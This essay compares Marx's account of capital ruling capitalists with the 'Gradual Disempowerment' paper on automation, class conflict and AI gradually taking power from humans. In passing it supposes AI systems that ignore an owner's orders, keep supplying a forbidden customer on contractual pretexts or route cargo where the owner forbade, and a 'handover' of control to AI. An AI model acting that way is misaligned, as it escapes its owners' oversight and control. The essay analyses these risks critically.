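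Song's *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models the objection. If L is the amount of work and AI does a share α of it, people do (1 − α)L. Each unit of their work earns a wage w and yields a surplus of e times that wage, so total surplus value is ew(1 − α)L, which approaches zero as α approaches 1. The rate of profit is this total divided by all the money spent on machines, AI and wages. In Song's numerical example, it starts at 86% and rises to 92% while AI is still more expensive than people and the amount of work is growing. It then falls to 44% when AI does about 65% of the work and to under 5% when AI does 99%.

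The model shows how long the decline could take to begin, and that profits may look excellent shortly before it. But it can't show that an automated economy would be unprofitable, because Song assumes that AI creates no new value. Suppose a company owns 100 robots, which maintain themselves and build ten more in a year. In Marx's accounting, the robots contain hardly any human labour, so the surplus is close to nothing. But the owner has ten more robots, and if she can exchange them for a house, the small surplus is unlikely to matter to her.

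The economist Branko Milanovic, who wrote the Jacobin article on falling profits, looks within Marx's theory for a way to avoid that fall. In the fuller version, *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* (2026), he suggests that automation will increase demand for things people prefer to get from people, such as nursing, coaching and figure skating. Suppose investors put £100 into an automated industry, of which £1 goes on wages, and £100 into care homes, of which £80 goes on wages. If the surplus equals the wages, the two industries together produce £81 of surplus. Marx thought that investors move their money until every industry earns the same rate of profit, here 40.5%, so the automated industry would earn £40.50 although its own workers had produced only £1 of it.

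The escape works only if the care homes make up enough of the economy. If investors put nine times as much into the automated industry as into the care homes, the common rate of profit is 8.9%. A reader of Milanovic's essay doubted that demand for human work would last, because children who grow up with AI music and AI stories may not see why a human version should cost more.

Milanovic adds a second argument that doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value. He asks who will buy the products if nobody earns wages. Another reader answered with a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. Every pound spent on finished goods or new equipment becomes someone's wages or profit. If workers spend all their wages, total profit must equal what capitalists spend on themselves plus what they invest. With no wages at all, owners who spend £30 billion on yachts and £70 billion on new machinery will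 together make £100 billion in profit.

Kalecki's result refutes the claim that profit requires wages. It doesn't guarantee that owners will keep spending, and their profits would vanish if they all postponed it. The result would still hold if AI systems ordered the machinery. This makes it more plausible that companies could trade mainly with each other, as they do in the production web that Critch and Russell imagine.

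Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, avoids the problem by treating the idea that bigger models could lead to AGI as false propaganda. But the claim that they couldn't is a prediction about engineering, which a theory of value can't establish.

Whether an economy without wage labour counts as capitalist is partly a matter of definition. Marx had good reasons for his definition, since he wanted to explain a society in which most people must work for someone else. But the definition doesn't protect anyone, because even if Song is right that surplus value would vanish, the question of who controls the robots would remain. Wage labour also gave workers a protection that describing it as "exploitation" can obscure, because employers needed them fit enough to keep working. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the worst regimes of the past eventually collapsed if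 they failed to meet basic human needs, a limit that a fully automated economy would not have.

### One owner in 1860 and after full automation

Suppose Marsden owns a spinning mill in Oldham in 1860 and employs 200 people. If each worker produces a shilling of surplus a day, he makes £3,000 a year, forty times what one of them earns. He has few good options when his rivals install faster machines, and he serves an end he didn't choose. He might like to run the mill to give the town steady work, but he can do that only while it pays.

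Marx's capitalist still has effective control over his mill. If he orders it to close at two on Saturdays, it closes at two. A few bad years would bankrupt him and put someone else in his place, but a human would still hold the position.

In a fully automated economy, Marsden's company would make cloth with no employees. AI systems would buy the fibre, set the prices and negotiate with other companies' AI systems. Marsden would lose orders if he approved each contract himself. But if his shares were valuable, he could sell some and do as he liked, so he would have more good options than he had in 1860. The people who would once have worked for him would have far fewer good options, because no employer would want their labour.

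The company still has to grow to keep up, but Marsden no longer has to want it to. In 1860 he had to get up early, watch his costs and put his profits back into the mill, and this discipline shaped his character. Now he can be idle, generous or drunk, and the AI will pursue growth without him. He is no longer the personification of capital in Marx's sense.

Whether Marsden still has effective control depends on whether the AI follows his orders. Suppose he discovers that a customer is using the company's cloth for something he finds repugnant, and he tells the AI to stop supplying that customer. He is in charge if the deliveries stop, however little he understands about the rest of the business. But if the AI keeps finding contractual reasons to continue, and he can't find a lawyer able to check them, his control is nominal.

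Marsden's counterpart at the automated company has already been replaced as a manager. He could also lose his place as an owner if the state seized his shares, if AI systems could own property and bought him out, or if the law let the company own itself. In the last two cases, no other person would replace him as owner. The Marsden of 1860 had some protection against this because a mill could not run without somebody to do his job. The owner of the automated company relies instead on his registered shares and a court willing to enforce his claim to them.

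## Whether Marx's account erases class conflict

Marsden could not set the price of yarn in 1860, and neither could any of the 200 people who worked in his mill. If rivals undersold him for long enough, they would all have to find another living. It is tempting to conclude that he and his spinners were on the same side, and a critic could complain that Marx's theory leads there:

1. Capital rules capitalists as well as workers.
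2. People who are subject to the same power form one dominated group.
3. So capitalists and workers form one dominated group, and the conflict between them is secondary.

Marx believed that capital rules capitalists, and the evidence on competition partly supports him. The argument is weak where it assumes that people under the same power form one group, because some of them may still have power over others. A private and the officer who orders him out of a trench are both subject to military law, and a court martial can punish either of them for disobedience. But the officer can also send the private to his death, a power the private doesn't have over him.

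People under the same power may share some interests. Marsden and his spinners would all have gained from a law that stopped rival mills from running through the night, but they would still have disagreed about wages.

### The same estrangement, felt differently

In *The Holy Family* (1845), Marx and Engels mocked the German journalist Jules Faucher for describing English factory owners and workers as a single "factory party". But the workers had refused to give money to the Anti-Corn-Law League, which many manufacturers backed because it campaigned for cheaper imported grain. Faucher thought the workers were too poor to give. The owners blamed ill will and Chartism, the movement for working men's right to vote, and Engels evidently thought the owners understood their workers better than Faucher did. Many workers suspected that employers wanted cheaper bread so they could pay lower wages.

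Marx wrote the part of the book that deals directly with the two classes. Edgar Bauer, another of its targets, had claimed that poverty and property make up a single whole. Marx agreed, but thought it was not enough to call them "two sides of a single whole", because what matters is the place each side occupies. He wrote that both classes present "the same human self-estrangement", meaning roughly that what people make and do has become a power outside their control. The owners feel "at ease and strengthened" in this condition because they recognise that power as their own, while the workers feel annihilated. So the owners try to preserve the arrangement and the workers try to end it.

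The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Lectures on the History of Moral and Political Philosophy*, quotes a translation in which the owners feel "at home in and confirmed by" their estrangement. This wording suggests that they feel affirmed as well as comfortable. An owner can see a mill with his name on it as proof of his own importance, while a spinner sees it as the place she has to be at six in the morning.

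Marx returned to the contrast in the 1864 manuscript. He thought the capitalist's overriding purpose, making value grow, was so miserable and abstract that the capitalist appears "just as much under the yoke" as the worker, though "from a different angle". Rodney Livingstone's translation goes further and calls the capitalist "enslaved". That sentence could be quoted to group the two classes together, but a few lines earlier Marx writes that the worker "stands higher than the capitalist from the outset". The capitalist finds complete satisfaction in the process, whereas the worker experiences it as enslavement and rebels. Marx adds that labour is a torment to the worker, while to the capitalist the same labour creates and increases wealth.

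Both passages depend heavily on how people feel, which is weak evidence. A spinner may enjoy her work and like her employer, and Marsden may lie awake worrying about the price of cotton. Contentment at work doesn't show that the conflict has gone. In the interview *work time and working class* (Postone and Thomas 2017), the socialist writer Martin Thomas recalls that the typical activist in the early social-democratic parties was a skilled worker who took pride in his craft. That pride made him more hostile to his employers, because he thought they made a mess of work that he and his colleagues knew how to do.

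Marx wrote in *The Holy Family* that what matters is what the proletariat is and what it will "historically be compelled to do", not what particular workers want. This is a reply to anyone who cites contented workers as evidence against class conflict, but it relies on a prediction of revolution that hasn't come true in most rich countries. The power owners and workers have over each other is better evidence of a conflict than their feelings or their expected future.

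### How owners pass on the pressure

The figures from chapter 12 of *Capital* show what an owner can do when competition cuts into his profit. Suppose he employs two workers, who each make 12 articles in a twelve-hour day for 5s. Materials and tools cost 6d an article. At the old price of 12d he made a profit of 2s a day, but a rival's new method has lowered the price to 10d.

| What the owner does | His daily result | What happens to the workers |
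|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Loses 2s | Each earns 5s for 12 hours |
| Cuts wages | Breaks even | Each earns 4s for 12 hours |
| Lengthens the day | Breaks even | Each earns 5s for 15 hours |
| Uses the new method with one worker | Makes 3s | One earns 5s for 12 hours and the other has no job |

The market puts pressure on the owner, but he can pass it on in any of the last three ways. He bears the whole loss himself only if he changes nothing, and he can't do that for long. He may do better if he can sell twice as many articles, because he can then use the new method, keep both workers and make 6s a day. Workers who are scarce or well organised can also refuse the longer day, but then they are in open conflict with the owner over who bears the loss from the lower price.

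A spinner whose wages fall has fewer ways to pass on the loss. She can't pay the grocer less for the same bread, so her family eats less or someone at home works harder to make the money last. The Danish philosopher Søren Mau (2021), in *'The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations'*, stresses that employers also depend on people who cook, clean and raise children without pay. He borrows Silvia Federici's phrase "double dependence" to describe a woman who relies on the wage of a man who relies on an employer. Pressure from a rival's cheaper method can therefore reach people at home who have never worked in the mill.

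Having a shared master intensifies the conflict between owners and workers rather than making it secondary, because competition gives the owner a reason to fight his workers that he might not have had otherwise. A kind owner with a comfortable profit may never think of lengthening the working day until the price of his product falls.

Owners who compete with one another can still unite against their workers. Mau cites Marx's description of capitalists as "hostile brothers", who quarrel over the division of what they have taken from workers. Preston's cotton masters sold in the same markets, but in October 1853 they closed their mills together so that workers demanding a 10% rise could not win it at one mill after another. The workers held out for months, with money collected in other towns, but went back in the spring without the rise.

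### Whether class is basic or derived

Some Marxists think the market's power over everybody is more basic than owners' power over workers. Moishe Postone, a historian at the University of Chicago, is the best-known example. He told Thomas that Marx's categories describe forms of domination that go beyond the rule of one class over others, because they "dominate the bourgeoisie as well". He said earlier ruling classes were free of this, and that aristocrats could do what they wanted until somebody stopped them. That exaggerates their freedom, since a medieval lord who neglected his defences could lose his land to a neighbour, but he did not have to run his estate according to market prices.

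Postone was arguing against the *operaisti*, Italian Marxists who from the 1960s explained the development of capitalism by workers' struggles. By his account, they believed workers caused the economic crisis of the 1970s by winning too much. He replied that they had no explanation of how anything other than wages could limit the growth of capital.

This dispute is about explanation, and Postone did not conclude that the classes form one group. He said that the bourgeoisie benefits enormously from the forms that dominate it. Stoetzler, in an article on Postone's main book, *Time, Labor, and Social Domination*, lists class struggle among Postone's central categories, as a driving force of capitalism. A critical review, *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination*, argues that his vocabulary still hides class struggle, because it reduces market competition, with all its connections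 to that struggle, to the "reconstitution of social labour time". Such wording can make it hard to notice that someone's working day has become longer.

Postone had a political reason for his caution about blaming capitalists. According to *Interseccionalidad y nuevas lecturas de Marx, ¿un encuentro posible?* (Llanos de la Guardia, 2023), he thought Nazi antisemitism was a distorted form of anti-capitalism. The Nazis identified money and finance with Jews, while treating industry and labour as natural and healthy. The German Marxist Michael Heinrich distinguishes personifying capital from "personalising" capitalism. A capitalist personifies capital when he follows only its logic. People personalise capitalism when they reduce its structures to the deliberate acts of individuals, for instance by blaming a wave of bank closures on a few greedy bankers. Heinrich agrees that this habit helps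 to explain modern antisemitism, but he doesn't think every case must be antisemitic.

One can avoid scapegoating owners without denying that they have power. According to *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital*, Heinrich and Mau read Marx as saying that capitalists exercise capital's economic power insofar as they act as its personifications. Competition may be why Marsden dismisses a spinner, but he is using the power his position gives him, and she loses her job because of his decision.

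The same article distinguishes vertical domination, the power of the capitalist class over the proletariat, from horizontal domination, the power of the market over society as a whole, including the capitalists. Mau takes the distinction from the historian Robert Brenner.

Both kinds of domination are impersonal. This is less obvious with vertical domination, because a worker has an identifiable employer. Marx explains it in the 1864 manuscript with an example of three capitalists. One hires the worker, another sells machines to the first, and a third sells the worker food. The worker can change employers or shops, but the three together own everything he needs to work or eat. He depends on all of them, and no particular one has to threaten him.

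*Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* ends with the question of how much responsibility the capitalist class bears for both kinds of domination, and describes both as things the proletariat endures. This counts against putting everyone in one group, because workers are subject to the market and to employers, while employers are subject only to the market. The workshop example also suggests part of an answer about responsibility, since the owner faces a loss of 2s a day from competition but has some choice about who bears it.

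Mau accepts that the market rules everyone, but complains that Postone, Heinrich and others make the rule of capitalists over workers secondary to it. He argues that class domination is necessary, though not sufficient, for the market's universal power. A family with its own land and tools can grow most of its food and ignore the price of yarn. Markets can govern a whole society only after most people have lost the means to provide for themselves and have to sell their labour to live.

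The political theorist Ellen Meiksins Wood, on whom Mau draws, traced this development to class power in *The Origin of Capitalism* (1999). She argued that English landlords controlled an unusually large share of the land and let much of it to tenants who had to compete for leases. A tenant who farmed less productively than his neighbours could lose the farm, whether or not he employed anybody. Competition thus took hold in English farming through landlords' power over their tenants. But Wood's history also shows that competition could bind people before most of them worked for wages, which fits less well with Mau's claim.

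A cooperative is a harder case for Mau. Suppose the two workers in the example own the workshop. At a price of 12d they have 12s a day left after paying for materials and tools, or 6s each. When the price falls to 10d, they have 4s each. They have no employer to blame, but they must still accept less, work longer or change their methods. Marx wrote in the third volume of *Capital* that the workers in a cooperative factory become their own capitalist.

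Mau could reply that capitalist firms pushed the price down, but an economy made up only of cooperatives could compete just as hard. Class domination may explain how competition came to govern whole societies without being necessary for it to continue. Class domination could also exist without competition. A single company that owned every mill in the country would have no competitors, but it could still dismiss a spinner who had nowhere else to go. Since either kind of domination can exist without the other, neither Postone's ranking nor the strong version of Mau's seems right. Mau's more modest claim, that the two are distinct and reinforce each other, is easier to defend.

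Mau also defines class more broadly than many Marxists do. He thinks the basic division is between people who control what everyone needs to live and people who don't, whether or not an employer extracts surplus from them. An unemployed spinner therefore belongs to the dominated class, although nobody is exploiting her. Postone made a related point by quoting the economist Ernest Mandel's remark that the only thing worse than being exploited is not being exploited. By Mau's definition, class divisions could survive in an economy that had stopped hiring people.

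### What it costs to lose or to leave

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that employers could hold out longer than workers in a dispute. A landlord, farmer or manufacturer could generally live for a year or two on what he already had without employing a single worker. Many workers could not last a week without a job, and few could last a month. Smith thought that in the long run the master might need the worker as much as the worker needed him, but that the master's need was less immediate.

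For the same reason, failure has different consequences for capitalists and workers. A capitalist who fails can live on his savings or, if he has none, become a worker, which may be humiliating but only puts him where the worker started. A worker who refuses every job on offer has no lower class to join and may be unable to pay for food. In *The Class Matrix* (2022), the sociologist Vivek Chibber argues that this helps to explain why workers so often put up with conditions they resent. Anyone who tries to organise the others risks losing the job they live on. If Chibber is right, the lack of revolutions in rich countries doesn't show that class conflict has faded.

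The comparison is less clear today than in 1860. A café owner who has borrowed against his house could lose the business and the house in the same month, while the barista might find another job within a week. Unemployment benefit also softens the loss of a job, and a nurse with a pension fund owns a little capital. Smith's contrast still holds between large owners and people with no savings, but many people are somewhere in between.

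*Analytical Marxism* states the usual claim that workers are forced to sell their labour power to some capitalist, even though the law leaves them free to choose their contracts. Cohen examined this claim in his essay *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). He pointed out that some immigrants had arrived in Britain with very little, worked extremely long hours and opened their own shops. Plenty of other workers could have done the same, and there were openings that nobody tried to take. It seemed to follow that most individual workers were free to stop being workers.

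Cohen then imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Anyone who picks it up can open the door and leave, but only one person can get out. If nobody else is trying to leave, each of the ten is free to go. But nine must stay whatever they do, so as a group they are not free. Cohen thought British workers were in a similar position. Any one of them might open a shop, but they could not all do it, because capitalism requires most people to work for somebody else. In an economy where every firm has one owner and 200 workers, at most one person in 201 can be an owner.

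Owners could not all sell their mills at once, but they could all stop being owners by giving the mills to the people who work in them. No law forbids this, and owners rarely do it because it would cost them so much. As a group, they remain owners because they prefer to. Workers as a group don't have the same choice, because the police would stop them from taking over the mills without the owners' consent.

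### What is left of the charge

Marx's idea of personification requires two classes, since in the 1864 manuscript the capitalist personifies capital and the worker personifies labour.

Marx also includes class conflict in his explanation, though a reader of chapter 12 of *Capital* could get the impression that he doesn't. In that chapter, the wage stays at 5s until living costs fall, the workers never strike, and all the action takes place between employers. The struggle over hours is in chapter 10. Summarising Marx as saying only that capital rules everybody leaves out how an owner responds to a lower price by lengthening the working day. Postone's readers are at some risk of missing this, because he treats class as the less basic relation and says less about who suffers when competition gets harder.

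Marx's remedy depends on class conflict, because he expected workers to take over production against the owners' resistance. Marsden's accounts suggest why he would resist. Suppose he puts £2,000 of his £3,000 a year back into the mill and lives on the other £1,000, while each of his 200 spinners earns £75. If Marsden and his spinners shared that £1,000 and the wages equally, each would have about £80 a year. Each spinner would gain roughly £5, and Marsden would lose about £920. The spinners would probably need other reasons to fight him, such as shorter hours or a say in how the mill was run.

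Postone's remedy is harder to pin down. He thought machines were making more and more workers superfluous, so the huge working class Marx relied on might never form. Thomas disagreed, pointing out that unemployment had shown no clear rising trend since the 1970s and that the people machines displaced had mostly found worse-paid work, for example as cleaners and security guards. Postone wanted a movement that looked beyond wage labour altogether, and he thought trade unions could not do this because their job was to defend wage labour. He admitted he wasn't sure where such a movement should start. But he agreed with Thomas that limiting the working day was crucial, and workers have usually had to win shorter hours from reluctant employers.

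## Whether gradual disempowerment erases class conflict

Marx needs both a capitalist and a worker to explain how capital grows, so his theory can't treat everybody as one group. Kulveit and colleagues can state their conclusion with only humans and AI systems. They predict "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions" in the lay summary of the conference version. "Humans" here includes the owner of a port and the dockers who work there. If AI-run cranes replace the dockers, the dockers lose their wages and can no longer close the port by striking, while the owner benefits from lower running costs and the end of strikes.

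### Whose wants count

The first footnote of *Gradual Disempowerment* defines alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively". The definition covers economies and states as well as AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues add that they are not arguing about whether these systems are ethical or just. This limit is reasonable, since one can worry that wages will disappear without first deciding whether they are fair.

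But people often want opposite things. The port owner wants the cranes and the dockers want their jobs, so some humans will get what they want whatever happens. To judge which outcome is better aligned with "what humans want", we have to decide whose wants count for more, which is close to the question of justice that the footnote sets aside.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate today's economy with a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all do their part, mostly out of self-interest. The paper explicitly presents this as the consumer's view and concedes in a note that the coffee supply chain has problems. A coffee picker might think the economy satisfies human wants less well. The paper also mentions human trafficking, an industry that exists because some humans pay for it.

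Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require the present economy to be good. A bean picker earns something because somebody needs the beans picked, and would earn nothing if a machine picked them more cheaply. They can therefore be right that most people have something to lose, even if some have much less than others.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the danger of a small group taking power only one sentence in its discussion of the economy. It notes that the existing debate often focuses on this danger, then says "we must also consider" that people may hand a great deal of power to AI systems. The word "also" shows that the paper is adding a second danger without denying the first, but most of what follows about the economy concerns the second.

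### Two futures with the same score

In a hypothetical country of ten million people with £10 trillion of wealth, AI does all the work and AI systems own a tenth of the wealth. The people could share the other £9 trillion equally, or ten of them could own all of it.

| | Shared equally | Owned by ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of wealth | 90% | 90% |
| AI share of wealth | 10% | 10% |
| Share of income paid as wages | 0% | 0% |
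| Wealth of a typical person | £900,000 | nothing |
| Fewest people who together own more than half of all wealth | about 5.6 million | 6 |

Both futures score the same on a measure of total human influence. Such a measure can also rank futures in an order that almost nobody would choose. If AI systems owned 20% and the people shared the rest equally, each person would have £800,000, but total human influence would be lower than in the country that ten people own.

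Several of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose do not distinguish between groups of humans. The researchers would track AI's share of the economy as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. These figures would be the same no matter which humans held the rest. The researchers would also track how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people, but not who owns either kind.

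Two of their other measures do better, though the first works only until full automation. It is the usual figure for labour's share of the economy, which today roughly separates people who live on wages from people who live on property. After full automation it would be zero in both futures, so it would stop being useful just when ownership mattered most. The second is whether democratic processes still influence outcomes. This would probably distinguish the two futures, since ten people who own everything can ignore an election more easily than a population of equal owners can.

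Kulveit and colleagues offer their economic measures as additions to the traditional ones, and economists already publish figures on who owns what. A statistics office could easily publish the AI share alongside the share of the poorest half of the population. But a government that used only the new measures could report that humans were safely in control even if ten people ran the country.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that measures of how much people use AI often don't distinguish uses that give them more power from uses that take it away. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may just be getting more done. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. Such interviews could also reveal who benefits, by showing whether programmers who finish by noon can go home or are given twice the work,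 in which case they may have gained nothing from AI.

The two futures also differ in how bad it would be to lose the remaining human control. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is a different case from a democracy losing it. If AI systems took everything from the ten owners, most people in that country would have no wealth to lose, though they might lose whatever the owners had been giving them.

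### Where the paper does distinguish between people

*Gradual Disempowerment* often discusses groups with different interests. Kulveit and colleagues list strikes among the ways people steer an economy, and expect unions to lose leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers. They say households will be able to buy less as labour's share of income falls, unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. In an appendix, they write that wealthy people and companies can sway politics in their own favour, often at everyone else's expense. They cite the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both governments and public attitudes.

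They also cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that a seemingly beneficial technology can make people worse off by making unequal kinds of state more competitive. The state that outcompetes the others may treat most of its people badly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI takes people's jobs, taxing AI's profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to work and cooperate, but it gains economic leverage over them once they depend on its payments. An unemployed dockworker might hesitate to join a protest if the government could stop paying his rent.

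People who depend on state payments are in conflict with the people who control those payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as the state gaining leverage over "humans", but the minister who approves the payments is also human.

### The criticism that "humanity" hides the winners

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) says he thinks the pressing conflict is "Humans vs Humans". He retells an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a yoghurt becomes superintelligent and gives the American government a plan to pay off the national debt, warning that any departure from it will wreck the economy. The government departs from the plan, the economy collapses, and the yoghurt demands supreme power in return for a rescue. Carvalho suggests that the yoghurt could be the human elite who will gain new forms of power through AI, although most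 viewers would take it to be AI itself.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho thinks democratic institutions have relied partly on elites' need for other people's labour. If AI and robots end that need, elites will have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to pay for a basic income. They might cut their ties with everyone else and retreat into "palace households". Carvalho calls the whole scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome.

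He adds that AI companies could deny a country access to their systems, which would be something like a national strike. Dockers can stop a country's trade because nobody else can unload the ships. If AI unloads them, the company that supplies the AI can stop the trade instead. Identifiable people would then gain the power that Kulveit and colleagues describe unions as losing.

In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick describes a loss that is also gradual and possibly irreversible, but doesn't require AI to gain any power of its own. He argues that AI will corrode liberal democracy if it works as intended, because it will amplify the existing concentration of capital. This could happen even while most people become materially better off. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* similarly warns of a future that "disenfranchises large sections of the public", whether or not the technology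 works well.

People who lose power to an oligarchy have opponents who benefit from their loss and will defend it. These accounts include that conflict, while a total for humanity leaves it out. Some of the likely winners are fairly open about which people will lose. International Socialist Organisation's *Artificial Intelligence as Class Struggle* quotes Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, telling MSNBC that AI will reduce the economic power of "humanities-trained—largely Democratic—voters".

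Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, ask who belongs to the "we" that AI threatens. They think a billionaire and a union member fear different things, because the billionaire will probably be using the technology while the union member has it used against her. In their view, the well-known story of an AI that is told to make paper clips and turns the whole Earth into them is really about capital, which has to keep growing whatever the consequences. They also suspect that talk of extinction makes job losses and surveillance look minor, and that it helps companies sell AI, since anything that could destroy humanity must be very powerful.

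The charge of distraction fits *Gradual Disempowerment* poorly. Job losses and surveillance are central to its argument, and a company hoping to sell more AI would gain little from its proposals to tax AI revenue and restrict what AI may own. The charge is fairer against some other warnings. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object that people who call AI a saviour and people who call it an existential threat both fail to address who is responsible for what it does.

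Some evidence suggests that research on existential risk has neglected the power of companies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found few that considered politics or the position of the largest technology firms. But they ran their search in September 2024, four months before Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, so their finding describes the literature that paper joined. The finding may help explain why a passage about unions or lobbying stands out in that literature.

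Blix and Glimmer's explanation of people's fears also has a weakness. Villarreal (2025), in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a Marxist review of their book, complains that they attribute fear of AI largely to professionals and managers who dread losing status, and never engage with the arguments that AI is dangerous. According to Villarreal, isolated teenagers on internet forums, who had little status to lose, began developing those arguments almost twenty years ago. Even if they had been anxious managers, their arguments could still be right.

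### A common threat and a focus on systems

If AI could eventually take power from the port owner as well as the dockers, there can be good reason to describe the threat as one to everyone, because a campaign that includes her will have more money and fewer enemies. One argument can also address both class conflict and the threat to everyone. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* introduces a socialist magazine article that took the danger of extinction seriously. It describes powerful industrialists who put enormous sums into AI while acknowledging that it could wipe out humanity.

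However, people can share a danger without being equally exposed to it. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, about 62% of first-class passengers survived, compared with about 25% of those in third class. Everyone on board had an interest in the ship missing the iceberg, but first-class passengers had a better chance of reaching a lifeboat. Members of an alliance against AI taking control could likewise have very different levels of protection if the alliance failed.

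Another defence of speaking about humans in general is that greed explains little. Some people have always wanted more power, so greed alone can't explain why they would succeed now when they failed before. The explanation has to include the conditions that let them succeed, such as soldiers who can't refuse orders or workers whose strikes no longer matter. Focusing on these conditions also suggests more remedies than waiting for better people to take charge.

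The gradual disempowerment argument is a good answer to anyone who blames AI's dangers on a few wicked billionaires, but a poor one to a class analysis, which is also about systems. Property law is part of the system and determines whether the savings from automated cranes go to one owner, to the dockers or to the public. Blix and Glimmer agree with Marx that the drive for profit binds even chief executives, but they still think people experience it differently depending on their class.

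### Owners who gain first and lose later

Carvalho's fear and that of Kulveit and colleagues could both come true, one after the other. The owners of AI might first gain influence at most people's expense ("concentration") and later lose it to the AI itself ("handover").

Some invented figures show how this affects an alliance. The port earns its owner £1 million a year with dockers and £5 million without them. A docker earns £40,000 a year, or receives £15,000 a year from the state if AI takes his job. If a handover happens, it comes twenty years after the automation, and neither receives anything afterwards.

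| What happens over forty years | Owner receives | Docker receives |
|---|---|---|
| The dockers keep their jobs | £40 million | £1.6 million |
| Concentration without a handover | £200 million | £600,000 |
| Concentration, then a handover | £100 million | £300,000 |

A handover after concentration is the worst outcome for both the owner and the docker, so they share an interest in preventing it. But the docker would prefer to stop before automation, and the owner after it. Even if she were certain a handover would follow, she would make more money by automating than by keeping the dockers. On these figures, she would side with the docker only if she expected to lose control within eight years.

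Money may be the wrong measure of her interests, because no profit would be worth a handover that killed her family. If she faced that outcome, she would have a strong reason to join the docker at once. Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction is a plausible result, but this will sway her only if she believes it before she automates. In the milder outcome they describe, in which humans stay rich while AI makes the decisions, she has much less reason to give up £4 million a year.

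She might instead pay for research to make AI obey its owner. If the research succeeded, it would help prevent a handover, and the docker would benefit to that extent. But it would also make concentration safer for her, because she could automate everything without fear of losing control. Research on AI alignment can therefore serve a common interest or one side's interest, depending on whose wishes the AI learns to follow.

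A bargain could still leave both the owner and the dockers better off. Suppose the port has 100 dockers and they receive half of its profit after automation. Each docker would get £25,000 a year from the port and £15,000 from the state, for a total of £40,000, the same as his old wage. The owner would get £2.5 million instead of £1 million. But it would be hard to make the bargain last. While the dockers are still working, they can strike if she breaks a promise. Ten years later they can only go to court, and the court may belong to a state that no longer needs them either. They would do better to demand voting shares before the cranes arrive than to accept a promise of payments afterwards.

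Owners also have to be able to stop a handover when they want to. Villarreal thinks Marx was wrong to say that capital rules capitalists as much as everyone else, because capitalists who don't compete too hard with one another can decide together not to invest. Concentration might make this easier, since fewer owners would have to agree. If Villarreal is right, concentration might also make those owners' rule last.

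The evidence for this is Villarreal's claim that capitalists have underinvested in industry since about 1979, but that is weak evidence about AI. A factory owner who declines to build another plant because it would earn little gives up little, whereas the port owner would have to refuse an investment that would multiply her profit by five. If she made the investment, she would also be dismissing the people best placed to warn her. An experienced docker might notice that the software was sending cargo somewhere the owner had forbidden, but there may be nobody to notice once the dockers are gone.

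Owners might not act together in any case. Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, whose skill with the sword was no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Many of the reformers who introduced conscription and abolished the samurai's privileges in the 1870s were samurai themselves. They gained high office in the new state while most of their class lost its position. Some owners of AI might similarly help bring about a handover because they expect to be among the few who benefit.

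The dockers' resistance may therefore protect the owners too, although neither side intends it. Blix and Glimmer report that American dockers went on strike in 2024 and demanded limits on automation. If such a strike succeeds, ports keep people who understand the work and can refuse to do it. An owner who defeats the strike becomes richer and more powerful for a time, but has fewer people to turn to if the AI stops obeying.

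### A verdict on each kind of erasure

Kulveit and colleagues do not deny that classes exist. The humans in their paper go on strike, lobby governments and rule over one another, though their use of "humanity" can sound like the "Man in general" whom Marx and Engels mocked.

*Gradual Disempowerment* leaves class conflict partly out of its explanation. To explain why people wouldn't notice the danger and stop it, the paper argues that the economy, culture and the state all push in the same direction. A simpler explanation is that some people would be making a great deal of money. The paper comes close to this when it says that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy, but it says little about the people who own those companies.

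Conflict also affects how far employers use AI. Blix and Glimmer describe the 2023 strikes, after which Hollywood writers won a contract that stopped studios from using AI to replace them, and actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them. Because of these terms, no one could have predicted the studios' use of AI from its cost alone.

This omission matters more for concentration than for a handover. Class conflict can speed up a handover or slow it down, but a handover can also happen without it. If workers owned every firm in a country in equal shares, there would be no capitalists, but the firms might still compete by letting AI make their decisions.

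The charge is most convincing when applied to the remedies. Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, better democratic processes and AI delegates to represent people's interests. They mention tools for collective bargaining but not unions, and they don't explain who could get these measures past the wealthy people they say sway politicians. An appeal to everyone makes sense for a ban on AI systems owning property, which would protect the port owner as well as the dockers. But she would have to pay a tax on her automated port, so the tax's supporters would need enough power to win without her.
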